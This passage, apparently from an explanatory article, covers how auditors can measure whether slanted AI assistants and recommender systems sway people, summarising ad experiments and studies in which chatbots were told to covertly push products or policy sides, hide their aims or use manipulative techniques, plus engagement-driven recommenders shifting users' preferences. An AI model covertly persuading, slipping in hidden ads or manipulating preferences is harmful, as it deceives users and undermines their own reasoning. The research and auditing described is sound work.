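or about 720,000 people per group. Lewis and Rao calculate that with 2 million people split evenly between the groups, the expected test statistic is 3.30. With 200,000 people it is only 1.04, and the retailer would fail to detect the effect 74% of the time, even with a looser threshold of 1.65.

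Those group sizes are only large enough to show whether the ads had any effect, but the retailer would rather know whether the ads were worth the money. It breaks even if the ads raise sales by 28 cents per person, and a 25% return means raising them by 35 cents. The 7-cent difference is a fifth of the full 35-cent effect, so detecting it takes 25 times as many people, or about 18 million per group. Lewis and Rao conclude that an informative experiment can easily require more than 10 million person-weeks, where a person-week is one person observed for one week. Ten of the 25 experiments were large enough to determine reliably whether the ads had any effect, and only three could reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even.

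The auditor of the savings assistant has an easier task than the retailer, as long as he records only which account people pick. A 2-point shift is 4% of the standard deviation of that choice, while 35 cents is about 0.5% of the standard deviation of spending. If he measured how much money people deposited, he might need samples closer in size to the retailer's. Lewis and Rao add that their results may not apply to small firms or new products.

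### Why more data without random assignment doesn't help

Even with records of 100 million people, a company can't reliably measure an ad's effect by comparing those who saw it with those who didn't, because advertisers choose their audiences. If people who see the ad would have spent an average of $7.70 without it, and everyone else $7.00, the comparison includes a 70-cent difference that the ad didn't cause. That is twice the effect the retailer is looking for, and recording more people doesn't reduce it.

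In the retail example, a successful campaign explains only 0.0000054 of the variation in what people spend. Lewis and Rao point out that an analyst without random assignment would have to account for every other difference between the groups to about that precision. In another of their examples, an ad costs half a cent per viewer and earns $30 of profit per sale, so it breaks even if it persuades one viewer in 6,000. They say that if the targeted viewers were 10% more likely to buy anyway, this difference would be 600 times the effect of the ad. That is correct if "10%" means 10 percentage points. If it means a tenth more likely, and 1% of people would buy anyway, the difference would be 0.1 percentage points, or six times the effect, which would still make the comparison useless.

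Real data contain errors of this size too. *Measuring the Effects of Advertising* (Lewis, Rao and Reiley, 2015) describes an experiment on about 1.6 million customers of a North American retailer. The randomized comparison suggested that ads on Yahoo had raised sales by nearly 5%, but this was not statistically significant. The experiment had a 21% chance of detecting an effect just large enough for the campaign to break even. The researchers then ignored the control group and compared people in the treatment group who had seen the ads with those who hadn't. This comparison suggested that the ads had reduced sales, and the estimated effect was three times as large and highly significant. Heavy Yahoo users saw more of the ads, and they happened to buy less from this retailer whether they saw the ads or not.

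In another case, people searched for a brand about twice as often on the day they saw its ad as on the days around it. But searches for the brand also jumped among people who had been randomly given an unrelated ad. People who are online enough to see an ad tend to do more of everything online that day, which Lewis and colleagues call activity bias. The ad itself raised searches by 5.1%. A study that compared an AI assistant's users with non-users could make the same mistake, since people may open an assistant on days when they are already arranging their finances.

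### Combining many experiments

Lewis and Rao's results concern what a company can learn from one campaign. *The Online Display Ad Effectiveness Funnel & Carryover* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2017) combined 432 experiments on Google's advertising network, with 2.2 billion observations. Of the 347 experiments that could measure visits to the advertiser's website, 195 showed a significant increase. If none of the ads had worked, about nine would have shown one by chance. Of the 184 experiments that recorded conversions, such as purchases or sign-ups, 53 showed a significant increase, compared with about five expected by chance.

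This is overwhelming evidence that online ads can change what people do. But the median increases of 17% in visits and 8% in conversions may not hold for other ads, because the advertisers had volunteered and had medium or large budgets, and the researchers left out experiments they expected to produce too few visits or conversions. Many of the individual experiments were also inconclusive. Similarly, an auditor who combined tests of hundreds of AI assistants could show that slanted assistants sway people in general without being able to tell whether a particular one did.

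### Getting by with fewer people

If only some of the users with the slanted assistant see the praise for A, the rest add random variation but no effect. An auditor can sometimes get a more precise estimate by leaving them out. He then has to leave out the matching people in the comparison group too, because people who see the praise may differ from those who don't. To do that, he needs to know who in the comparison group would have seen the praise.

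Johnson, Lewis and Reiley (2017), in *When Less Is More*, solved this problem for a retailer's ads by showing the comparison group an unrelated ad in the same places. They could then leave out sales that the retailer's ads could not have affected, about half of the data. This made their estimates 31% more precise, as if they had increased their sample from 3 million users to 5.3 million. They found that the ads had raised sales by 3.6%.

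The developer of the savings assistant could do much the same by recording, for each user of the even version, whether the slanted version would have praised A. If half of users reach the point where that praise would appear, the auditor needs 19,600 users per group instead of 39,000, because he can leave out those who never reached it and compare the 9,800 in each group who did. He can't collect these records himself, so he depends on the developer to keep them.

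Information about users from before the experiment can also reduce random variation. Someone who deposited a lot of money last month will probably deposit a lot this month with either assistant. The auditor can use last month's deposit, X, to adjust this month's, Y:

adjusted Y = Y − θ × (X − average X)

He chooses θ so that X predicts as much of Y as possible. Technology companies call this method CUPED, for "controlled-experiment using pre-experiment data", and Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Trustworthy Online A/B Testing*, mention Netflix, Microsoft and Meta among its users. It multiplies the variance by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between X and Y. The number of people the auditor needs falls in the same proportion:

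| Correlation with earlier behaviour | Reduction in sample size |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 25% |
| 0.7 | 49% |
| 0.9 | 81% |

The slant must not have affected X, or the adjustment could remove part of the effect the auditor is trying to measure. The choice of θ matters too. At ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, one common version of the method uses a single θ for both groups. In about one experiment in 1,000, this version more than tripled the standard error instead of reducing it. Zhang and colleagues, several of whom work at ByteDance, recommend calculating a separate θ for each group.

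Earlier behaviour often predicts later choices only weakly. In the retail experiment, Johnson and colleagues had each customer's demographic details and two years of past purchases, but these improved precision by only 5%, about as much as adding 10% more users would. Many people go years between opening savings accounts, so there may be no earlier choice to use.

The auditor could instead ask users, before they open the assistant, which account they lean towards. In the first section's invented table, users who leaned towards an account picked it nine times in ten with the even assistant. Comparing users only with others who had the same leaning would cut the variance by about half, so the auditor would need about 4,800 users per group instead of 9,800.

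When the auditor assigns whole communities, he gains most from predicting how they differ from one another, because those differences add the most to the standard error. In *CUPED on Steroids*, Pankratev and Arora (2026) develop adjustments for experiments of this kind, including ones in which a company switches an entire area back and forth between two versions. They combine records from several earlier periods with the time of day and each area's typical level. They also derive a limit on how much any such adjustment can achieve. For the savings accounts, even an auditor who knew every user's leaning could not predict which one in ten of the people leaning towards A would pick B, so he would still need thousands of people to average out that uncertainty.

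## What have experiments with slanted AI assistants found?

The savings assistant is hypothetical, but several research teams have built real assistants with a known slant and randomly assigned people to use them. Some of these assistants shifted opinions or choices by far more than 2 percentage points, and most of their users didn't notice. In other tests, the AI had no measurable effect or did worse than a few cards with arguments on them.

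### Changing opinions

In March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues at Cornell Tech published two experiments in *Science Advances* on AI autocomplete, which suggests how to finish a sentence. More than 2,500 participants wrote short essays on questions such as whether felons should be allowed to vote. Some wrote on their own, and others received suggestions from an AI that the researchers had biased towards one side. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant writing about whether the death penalty should be illegal typed "In my view," and the AI offered to finish the sentence with an argument for a ban.

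Participants then rated their own position from 1 (no) to 5 (yes). On average, those who had received biased suggestions moved almost half a point closer to the AI's side than those who had not. Science News gives no margin of error, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If each group had 500 people and their ratings had a standard deviation of 1.3 points, the standard error of the difference would be 0.08 points. The average shift would be about the same whether half of the participants had moved by one point or one in eight had moved from 1 to 5.

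To test whether the suggestions worked simply because they contained arguments, the researchers compared them with ready-written arguments. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions had the stronger effect. The researchers think this is because people who use the suggestions in effect write the biased view themselves, which can change what they believe. This explains at most part of the effect, because the shift also appeared among people who saw the suggestions but accepted none of them.

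*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, a model made by the researchers' employer, Google DeepMind. Across nine studies, 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India considered a public policy, two investment funds or two health supplements. They gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after learning more about the topic. About a third learned by turning over cards with arguments on them, and the rest chatted with Gemini for at least five exchanges.

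The researchers told Gemini to push one side and keep this goal to itself. In half of the chats they gave it only the goal, and told it not to deceive anyone or make up facts. In the other half they also told it to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. They counted four outcomes:

- Strengthened belief: someone who was undecided or already on the promoted side moved at least half of the remaining distance to that end of the scale.
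- Switched sides: someone who had started on the other side crossed the midpoint.
- Agreed to act: she signed a petition, or asked to talk to a financial or health adviser.
- Committed money: she gave up some of her bonus for a donation or a supplement trial, or staked a bonus on her investments.

The table compares each kind of chat with the cards, using odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the share of people who had it divided by the share who didn't. In the finance studies, 35% of people switched sides after reading the cards (odds of 0.54), and 62% switched after chatting with the Gemini that had only the goal (odds of 1.65). Dividing 1.65 by 0.54 gives an odds ratio of about 3.05. A ratio of 1 means the outcome was equally common after the chat and after the cards. The 95% ranges are in brackets.

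| Outcome | Topic | Gemini had only the goal | Gemini also had the techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | Public policy | 1.39 (1.12–1.73) | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) |
| Strengthened belief | Finance | 3.53 (2.71–4.61) | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) |
| Strengthened belief | Health | 0.73 (0.58–0.93) | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) |
| Switched sides | Public policy | 1.83 (1.43–2.35) | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) |
| Switched sides | Finance | 3.05 (2.33–3.98) | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) |
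| Switched sides | Health | 0.79 (0.62–1.02) | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) |
| Agreed to act | Public policy | 1.25 (1.06–1.48) | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) |
| Agreed to act | Finance | 1.16 (0.93–1.45) | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) |
| Agreed to act | Health | 1.05 (0.85–1.29) | 1.07 (0.87–1.32) |
| Committed money | Public policy | 1.25 (0.98–1.58) | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) |
| Committed money | Finance | 1.38 (1.16–1.63) | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) |
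| Committed money | Health | 1.02 (0.77–1.36) | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) |

Thirteen of the 24 ranges are entirely above 1, ten include 1, and one is entirely below 1. The chats changed people's beliefs more than their actions. The finance chats persuaded many people to prefer a different fund, but hardly changed how many asked for a financial adviser (19%, compared with 17% after the cards). In the health studies, neither kind of chat had a detectable effect on what people did.

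Gemini could have influenced people even where the ratio is 1, because the cards were slanted too. The experiment measured how much more persuasive a slanted chat is than slanted cards, whereas the auditor of the savings assistant wants to compare a slanted chat with an even one. This matters most for the health studies, where the cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews from focus groups. In those studies, the Gemini given only the goal strengthened 50% of people's preferences, while the cards strengthened 58%. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that built-in safeguards on health topics may also have made the chats less engaging. Participants rated the health chats as more repetitive and less helpful than the other chats.

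Some of the studies with null results may have missed small effects. In the policy studies, 12.1% of people donated some of their bonus after the cards, compared with 14.6% after either kind of chat. The researchers would have needed about 2,800 people per group to detect a difference of that size with 80% power, but they had about 1,200.

The paper also reports large differences between countries, especially between India and the other two. But these comparisons combine all the conditions, so they show that people in some countries changed their minds or signed petitions more often, not necessarily that Gemini influenced them more.

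### Changing purchases

In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that worked advertisements into its replies. They paid 179 participants $5 each to spend about half an hour with it on tasks such as planning meals and drafting a cover letter. One version of the chatbot had no ads, one had unlabelled ads and one marked replies containing ads with a small "Sponsored" link. Each version ran on either GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5, making six groups of about 30 people.

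In a later article, *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads into its responses*, Tang and Shin (2026) say that the ads "influenced people's choices about products". The evidence for this is weak because the experiment didn't ask participants to choose a product, so there is no p0 or p1 to compare. It recorded what people typed and how they felt. Of the 119 participants whose chatbot showed ads, 27 asked it about an advertised product. With GPT-4o, people rated the chatbot with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than the one without ads. Twenty-one participants said they would follow the chatbot's suggestions in real life, but this count includes people who saw no ads. Even if the researchers had counted purchases, with groups of 30 they could have reliably detected only shifts of about 36 percentage points or more from a baseline of 50%.

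*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured what people chose. In two experiments, 2,012 people who often read e-books browsed a catalogue of real Kindle titles and picked one to receive. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as "sponsored", so people who ignored promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. This gave the researchers a baseline even before they compared the groups.

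| What participants used | Picked a sponsored book | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 18.3–26.5% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first and described them neutrally | 26.8% | 22.5–31.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people to pick sponsored books | 61.2% | 56.4–65.9% |
| The persuading chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 50.6–60.4% |
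| The persuading chatbot, told to hide what it was doing | 40.7% | 35.9–45.5% |

Replacing the search page with a neutral chatbot made no significant difference. Telling the chatbot to persuade people added 34 points. An auditor could expect to detect an effect that large with about 30 people per group. Five AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced similar results.

### What the result implies about one reader

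Suppose one participant talked to the persuading chatbot and picked a sponsored book. Would she have picked an unsponsored one if the chatbot had described the books neutrally? With p0 at 26.8% and p1 at 61.2%, the probability of necessity is at least

(61.2 − 26.8) / 61.2 = 56%

and it could be 100%. So the persuasion more likely than not changed her choice, which nobody could say of a user of the slanted savings assistant.

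Both percentages are estimates from a few hundred people, so the lower limit could be anywhere from about 48% to 63% after allowing for sampling error. The relative risk is 2.3, with a range from 1.9 to 2.7. Her claim would pass the courts' doubling rule but fail the stricter version, which requires the whole range to be above 2. If she compared the persuading chatbot with the search page instead, the lower limit would be 63% and the relative risk would pass both versions. So whether she could win might depend on what the court thinks the shop would have offered her instead of the persuading chatbot.

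Most of the effects in the Gemini studies are much too small to show that Gemini changed a particular person's choice. In the policy studies, 33.6% of people signed a petition for the promoted side after reading the cards, and 38.8% signed after chatting with a version of Gemini that was given only the goal of promoting that side. For someone who signed after the chat, the probability that they would not have signed after reading the cards instead (the probability of necessity) is between 13% and 100%.

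### Did people notice?

About three quarters of the participants who used the biased autocomplete called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News. They also tended not to notice that their own views had changed, Scientific American reports. AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) describes an earlier version of the experiment, in which Naaman's team found much the same. Naaman said then that writing with an AI "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded", because people feel they are expressing their own thoughts with a little help.

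Participants in the Gemini studies rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that the chatbot had given them "a balanced and objective perspective". In the policy studies, the average was 3.7 when Gemini was given only the goal and 3.5 when it was also given the manipulative techniques. So people leaned towards calling it balanced, although it was set up to push one side. In the health studies, the averages were around 2.5, which suggests that people can sometimes tell when a chatbot is slanted.

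Participants who saw ads in Tang and colleagues' chatbot usually noticed the brands but often had an innocent explanation for them. One thought the chatbot had mentioned Coursera and LinkedIn "simply because they are popular". This was reasonable, since a chatbot without ads would sometimes recommend Coursera too. About half of the participants whose chatbot labelled its ads did not notice the label.

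In the book experiment, only 22% of people who used the persuading chatbot reported any bias, and only 15% did when it was told to hide its persuasion. Those who reported bias were mostly right about which books the chatbot had promoted (80% and 68% of the books they named, respectively, were sponsored). A few people can therefore spot this kind of influence from one conversation, at least when it is forceful. Hiding the influence also weakened it, reducing the effect over the neutral chatbot from 34 points to 14. Comparing groups still easily detected the 14-point effect, although 85% of the people exposed to the hidden persuasion reported no bias.

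Warnings did little to reduce the assistants' influence. Naaman told Scientific American that his team had warned people about the bias before or after they wrote, and "nothing helped". In the book experiment, the warning and labels lowered the share of people who picked a sponsored book by 6 points, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Its 95% range runs from a reduction of about 12 points to an increase of 1, so they may have helped somewhat.

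*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports a partial exception. ChatGPT spent three rounds trying to correct people's mistaken beliefs about economics, and it persuaded them less if they saw it as politically biased. Perhaps people resist more when they think an AI is biased against their political side than when they hear only that it may be biased. If so, the autocomplete experiments don't show that warnings can never work.

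### Manipulative techniques and their results

Akbulut and colleagues tested whether an auditor could skip these experiments and simply count how often an assistant uses manipulative techniques. They measured a model's propensity, which is how often it uses these techniques, separately from its efficacy, which is how often people change their beliefs or behaviour after talking to it.

The researchers looked for eight techniques in the policy chats, including false promises, false urgency and making people doubt their own perception. At least one appeared in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when they had told it to use such techniques, and in 8.8% when they had given it only the goal. Yet the two groups of participants changed their beliefs and signed petitions at about the same rate. Across the policy, finance and health studies, the instructions to use the techniques made a significant difference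 to only three of the 12 outcomes: strengthened beliefs in finance, and both kinds of belief change in health.

People were less likely to move towards Gemini's side when it appealed to fear or guilt in their chats, and more likely to when it blamed or disparaged some group of people. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to fear and guilt because a participant was already resisting. To find out whether the techniques themselves affected persuasion, the researchers would have to assign each one at random.

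Counting the techniques is also difficult. The researchers used another AI model to count them. It was right 95% of the time on clear examples that experts had labelled, but agreed with human raters on only 57% of borderline cases.

So an auditor who counts an assistant's manipulative techniques still can't determine how many people it has swayed. The count can still be useful, though. Akbulut and colleagues consider manipulation a harm in itself, even when it doesn't work, because it undermines a person's ability to reason.

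### Rewritten posts and a simulated network

An AI can also affect opinions by changing what people say to each other. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) studied tools meant to improve a social media post before the user publishes it. LinkedIn offered such a tool for more than two years.

The researchers tested nine AI models without human participants. They gave the models human-written texts on 13 disputed topics and asked for better versions that kept the writer's meaning. They then used software to score the opinion in each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) and compared each rewrite with its original. To be cautious, they left out rewrites that had changed sides, since a user would probably not publish those.

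Each model made some posts more favourable to their topic and others less so, and only the average over hundreds of posts revealed its slant. The models mostly leaned the same way. According to the University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation*, their slant was towards gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism, and against atheism and the death penalty. Google's Gemma 3 had a statistically significant slant on every topic in the set of Twitter posts.

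Asking a model for its opinion would not reliably have revealed the slant in its rewrites. Across models and topics, the correlation between the two was only 0.41. The models' stated opinions of atheism were favourable, but their rewrites made other people's posts about it less favourable.

Everything up to this point is measured. To estimate how the slant might spread, Tsirtsis and colleagues turned to a simulation. In their model, each person repeatedly updates her opinion by averaging her original view with what she reads from the people she follows:

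new opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion in the posts she reads

Here λ is her stubbornness, between 0 and 1. The AI changes the posts, so she reads a slanted version of what her contacts think. Her own opinion moves a little, her next post reflects this, and the AI slants that post as well.

Suppose λ is 0.3 for everyone, the AI would shift the average post by 2 points if nobody had yet influenced anyone else, and it passes on 90% of any later change in people's opinions. After one round, the average opinion has moved by 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 points. In the next round, people read posts that the AI has shifted by 2 points and that also carry 90% of the earlier 1.4 points, so the total becomes 0.7 × (2 + 1.26) = 2.3 points. The total grows by less each round and settles at 3.8 points, nearly twice the AI's slant. If people were less stubborn, with λ at 0.1, it would settle at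 9.5 points.

The researchers ran a version of this model on the real follower links of about 80,000 Twitter users, using the slant measured in Gemma's rewrites. When 60% of users let the AI edit all their posts, the final shift reached 8.9 times the AI's one-off slant under the most favourable combination of settings. However, the researchers made up the users' opinions, their stubbornness and how many of them used the tool. Other researchers have found that models of this type describe some real groups fairly well, but nobody has observed AI rewriting shift a real social network in this way.

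If such a shift did happen, an ordinary experiment would miss much of it. Suppose LinkedIn had given the tool to a random half of its users and then compared the two halves' opinions. Both halves would have read the same slanted posts, so their opinions could have shifted together, leaving little difference to measure. This is the failure of non-interference that the first section described.

### One line in Grok's instructions

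Tsirtsis and colleagues also tested Grok, the AI model that explains posts to users of X, formerly Twitter. They gave Grok the instructions that X has published for its "Explain this post" button, along with 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life. They asked it to explain each post five times. Each explanation contained three claims, for a total of 1,170, and another AI model judged which side each claim supported.

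For pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post and 10% opposed it, while for pro-life posts, more than half supported it and 4% opposed it. The researchers estimated that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one, with a 95% range from 9 to 38 points.

They then removed each of the four guidelines in the instructions in turn. One was for Grok to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives". Removing it shrank the gap by 20 points (11 to 28 points), and the remaining gap was no longer statistically significant. Removing any of the other three did not have this effect.

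Anyone could have read that guideline, but it doesn't mention abortion, and a reader could hardly have predicted which way it would push the answers. The researchers found the bias by comparing hundreds of answers with and without the guideline.

The audit covered one topic and used a copy of the feature built from its published instructions. It measured only what Grok wrote, so whether reading the explanations changed anyone's view of abortion is unknown.

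### Paid participants and single sessions

In the Gemini, advertising and book experiments, researchers paid people to complete a task and measured the result in the same session. The effects could be smaller or larger in ordinary life, for several reasons.

Participants may not care much about the choice. In the book experiment, people could swap their book for a $1 bonus, and 61% to 70% of each group did. In a pilot that offered $2, almost everyone took the money. So most participants seem to have valued their book at less than a dollar. People with weak preferences are the easiest to sway, and the same chatbot would probably have had less success with people choosing a car or a pension.

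Salvi and colleagues reply that people who had used the persuading chatbot kept their books about as often as everyone else, and take this as a sign of real conviction. They also told participants which books had been promoted and let them decide again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points after persuasion, 3 after the neutral chatbot and 1 after the search page. Most people who had kept a book still wanted it. This is good evidence that the chatbot didn't leave people with books they disliked, but it doesn't show what would happen when more is at stake.

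Akbulut and colleagues used real bonuses so that participants' decisions would have financial consequences. They acknowledge that an online study is still removed from real life and that no participant was harmed. They argue that deliberately harming participants would be unethical, and that small effects on individuals in an experiment can indicate large effects on a society. Participants also had to exchange at least five messages with Gemini, whereas ordinary users can stop after one. If many did, the average effect would be smaller.

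A short experiment can also understate an influence. Tang and colleagues point out that their chatbot had only half an hour to learn about each person, so its ads were less personal than those of a chatbot someone had used for months. Their chatbot also put an ad in every reply to which one was even remotely relevant. A commercial chatbot might show fewer ads, which users would find less annoying but harder to spot.

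Companies' own systems may be less slanted than the ones researchers build. Tang and Shin note that OpenAI has begun to show ads in ChatGPT but says it won't let them alter the chatbot's answers. The experiments with autocomplete, Gemini and books show what an assistant can do when someone tells it to take a side, but they don't measure how often companies do this.

None of these experiments followed people for days or weeks to see whether the effect lasted. Naaman's team was still studying this question when it published its earlier autocomplete experiment in 2023, according to AIhub. Whether the effect lasts hardly matters for some choices, such as buying a book, because the shop has the money even if the buyer later changes her mind, but it matters a great deal for elections. Naaman told Science News that to change the result of one, "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". But his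 participants rated their positions just after writing an essay, and a voter who read the same suggestions in September might well have forgotten them by November.

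## How are preference shifts caused by recommender systems estimated?

The experiments with slanted assistants measured people's opinions and choices within a single session. Many people use a recommender system every day for years, so it has far more time to change what they want. Such a change, called a preference shift, is hard to measure because platforms record people's behavior, which can change even when their preferences don't.

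### Changed wants or a changed menu

Suppose a video app offers a user ten videos at a time, and she is twice as likely to click on a given cooking video as on a given political one. In January the app offers her five of each, so a third of her clicks go to politics. By June, two thirds of her clicks go to politics. Her taste may have changed, or the app may have offered her more political videos.

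| | Cooking videos offered | Political videos offered | Her taste | Clicks on politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 5 | 5 | Cooking, 2 to 1 | 33% |
| June, if only the menu changed | 2 | 8 | Cooking, 2 to 1 | 67% |
| June, if only her taste changed | 5 | 5 | Politics, 2 to 1 | 67% |

An auditor who has only a user's clicks can't tell whether her preferences changed or the app changed which videos it offered her. If he also has a record of what the app offered, he can check whether she is still twice as likely to click on a cooking video as on a political one.

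Even then, the auditor has to assume something about how people's preferences affect what they click. Suppose the app still offered five videos of each kind but moved the political ones to the top of the screen, and the user tends to click on whatever is near the top. Her clicks would shift towards politics even though her taste hadn't changed. An auditor who assumed that the order didn't matter would conclude that she had come to prefer politics.

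One way to estimate people's preferences could be to ask them what they like. But most platforms learn from purchases, searches and the time people spend on an item rather than ratings, according to *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026). These signals are ambiguous, since someone may watch a video to the end because they enjoy it or because it makes them angry.

### Inferring preferences from clicks

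Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) developed an early method for separating the two explanations. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, they proposed that before launching a new recommender, a company should estimate how it would change users' preferences.

They were especially worried about systems that companies train to maximise engagement, such as clicks and viewing time, over a long period. Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because there is more content for them, or because people with strong tastes click more than people with mild ones. Such a system can therefore increase engagement by moving users towards the preferences that are easier to satisfy. A company that tracks only engagement would see this as an improvement.

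In the model, each user has a list of numbers, *u*, for how much she values different qualities in a video. Each video has a matching list, *x*, for how much of each quality it contains. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives the video's value to her. If she gives cooking a 1 and politics a 0.3, a pure cooking video is worth 1 to her and a pure political video is worth 0.3.

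Nobody can observe *u*, so Carroll and colleagues assume a rule that connects it to clicks. If each video appears once on the menu, the rule is

chance of clicking on a video = e^(β × its value) / sum of e^(β × value) for all the videos on offer

Here β measures how consistently she picks what she values. If β is zero, she clicks at random, and if it is very large, she almost always clicks on the video she values most. When β is 1, she is about twice (e^0.7 times) as likely to click on the cooking video as on the political one. Economists call this rule a conditional logit model.

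β only multiplies the value in the rule. If a user starts clicking on cooking more consistently, she may have come to like it more, or she may just be paying more attention. The researchers need a further assumption about β to tell these apart.

They then train a neural network on records of what earlier recommenders offered and what people chose. The training has three steps, which they repeat across many users and moments:

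1. The network takes in everything a user has been offered and has chosen so far, and gives a probability to each set of preferences she might now have.
2. The click rule turns those probabilities into a prediction for the next menu.
3. The training adjusts the network so that the video she really chose gets a higher probability.

Suppose the network gives a 70% probability that she prefers cooking videos to politics videos by 2 to 1, and a 30% probability that she prefers politics videos by 2 to 1. If the next menu has five videos of each kind, the predicted chance that she clicks on a politics video is 0.7 × 33% + 0.3 × 67%, or 43%.

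The network can learn from the records how preferences change, so nobody has to specify this in advance. For example, if people become more likely to choose politics from the same menu after watching several political videos, the network can learn that pattern.

To test a new recommender, the researchers have it choose a menu for a simulated user. They use the network and the click rule to simulate her click, add the click to her history, and use the network to update her preferences. They repeat this for as many steps as they want to look ahead, and average the results over many users. The network's predictions could be poor if the new recommender produces histories unlike any in the records. Carroll and colleagues hope that using records from many different recommenders will reduce this problem.

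### "Safe shifts"

Even with a perfect forecast of users' preferences, a company wouldn't know whether it should launch the recommender. People's tastes change anyway, and someone who discovers opera through an app may be glad she did.

Carroll and colleagues choose some preference changes that they are fairly willing to trust, which they call "safe shifts", and flag any recommender that moves users far from these. They don't try to define a bad shift. Their simplest candidate for a safe shift is no change at all, so a user's initial preferences serve as the standard. They call this crude because it treats every change of taste as suspicious.

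Their other candidate is the change that would happen if the recommender picked its menus at random. Ideally, they would compare users with people who could see everything on the platform and choose freely from it. No such people exist, so they use random menus as an approximation, since randomly picked menus can't be designed to steer anyone.

A user's distance from a safe shift is calculated from the videos she chooses. Each video adds its value under her current preferences minus its value under the safe ones. Suppose she originally valued politics at 0.3 and now values it at 1. If her initial preferences are the safe standard, a political video adds 0.7 to the distance. If the standard is instead what she would prefer by now after seeing random menus, and she would then value politics at 0.6, the video adds only 0.4.

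But random menus are biased towards whatever is most common on the app. If 80% of the videos are about politics, a random recommender will offer mostly politics, and the method will count a drift towards politics as natural. The company decides what is on the app, so it can influence the standard its recommender is judged against. The method can also flag changes that are harmless or good. Carroll and colleagues accept this because they would rather investigate a harmless recommender than miss a manipulative one.

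A company could also use the safe shifts when training a recommender. Carroll and colleagues trained "penalized" recommenders to raise the sum of three scores: the value of the chosen videos under users' current preferences, under their initial preferences, and under the preferences they would have had with random menus.

### A test on simulated users

Carroll and colleagues tested this method only on simulated users, because checking its estimates requires knowing people's true preferences, which nobody can observe. The simulated users' preferences change according to a rule adapted from an economic theory. At each step, users move towards preferences that they expect the recommender to satisfy more easily, but not so far that they give up too much of what they value now.

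The researchers generated 10,000 sequences of ten choices each. They trained the network on 7,500 of them and checked it on the other 2,500. The network estimated preferences almost as well as a calculation that used the true rule. It also did well when they gave it a somewhat incorrect click rule.

They then compared several recommenders. A short-sighted recommender tries to get the best result from the next menu, and a long-horizon one tries to get the best total over many menus. The scores are averages over 1,000 simulated sequences:

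| Value of the chosen videos | Short-sighted | Long-horizon | Long-horizon, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Under initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Under random-menu preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but by changing its users' preferences. The videos they chose had about zero value by their initial preferences and negative value by the preferences they would have developed with random menus. The penalized version raised the sum from 6.33 to 16.05.

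The penalized version's engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, a loss of about 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but a platform that sells advertising might not accept it. The researchers trained the penalized version to raise the sum they measured, so the higher sum shows that the training worked but leaves open whether users would be better off.

The penalized recommender scored higher under users' initial preferences than under their current ones. It seems to have kept recommending what users used to want. Carroll and colleagues warn against using a system to keep preferences from changing.

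Those scores come from an easy version of the problem, in which the researchers knew exactly how preferences changed. When they scored the same recommenders with the trained network instead, the ranking stayed the same, so an auditor would still have picked the right recommender, but the unpenalized long-horizon system looked less harmful than it was. Its videos were worth an estimated 2.05 under random-menu preferences, when the true figure was −1.09.

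The test can't show how often real recommenders manipulate people, because the researchers designed it so that a recommender could benefit from manipulation. They made users click more consistently when the users' preferences were near either of two points, which gave a recommender something to gain by shifting preferences toward those points. In 2022 they wrote that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence on preferences happens in practice.

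### Two million Netflix viewers

Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) have since fitted a similar kind of model to real people in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*. They used five weeks of Netflix viewing in early 2025 by about two million Americans, who could choose from some 7,000 films and shows. All six researchers had worked for Netflix as employees or contractors.

In the Netflix researchers' model, a viewer picks one title a day or watches nothing. As in Carroll's method, a network estimates her current preferences from her past choices, and a logit rule converts that estimate into the probability that she picks each title. The model also adds a bonus to a title's appeal when the home page recommends it. The bonus depends on the title and on where it appears, such as in the large banner at the top or among the first 25 recommendations. This separates the effect of the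 recommendation from the viewer's existing preference for the title.

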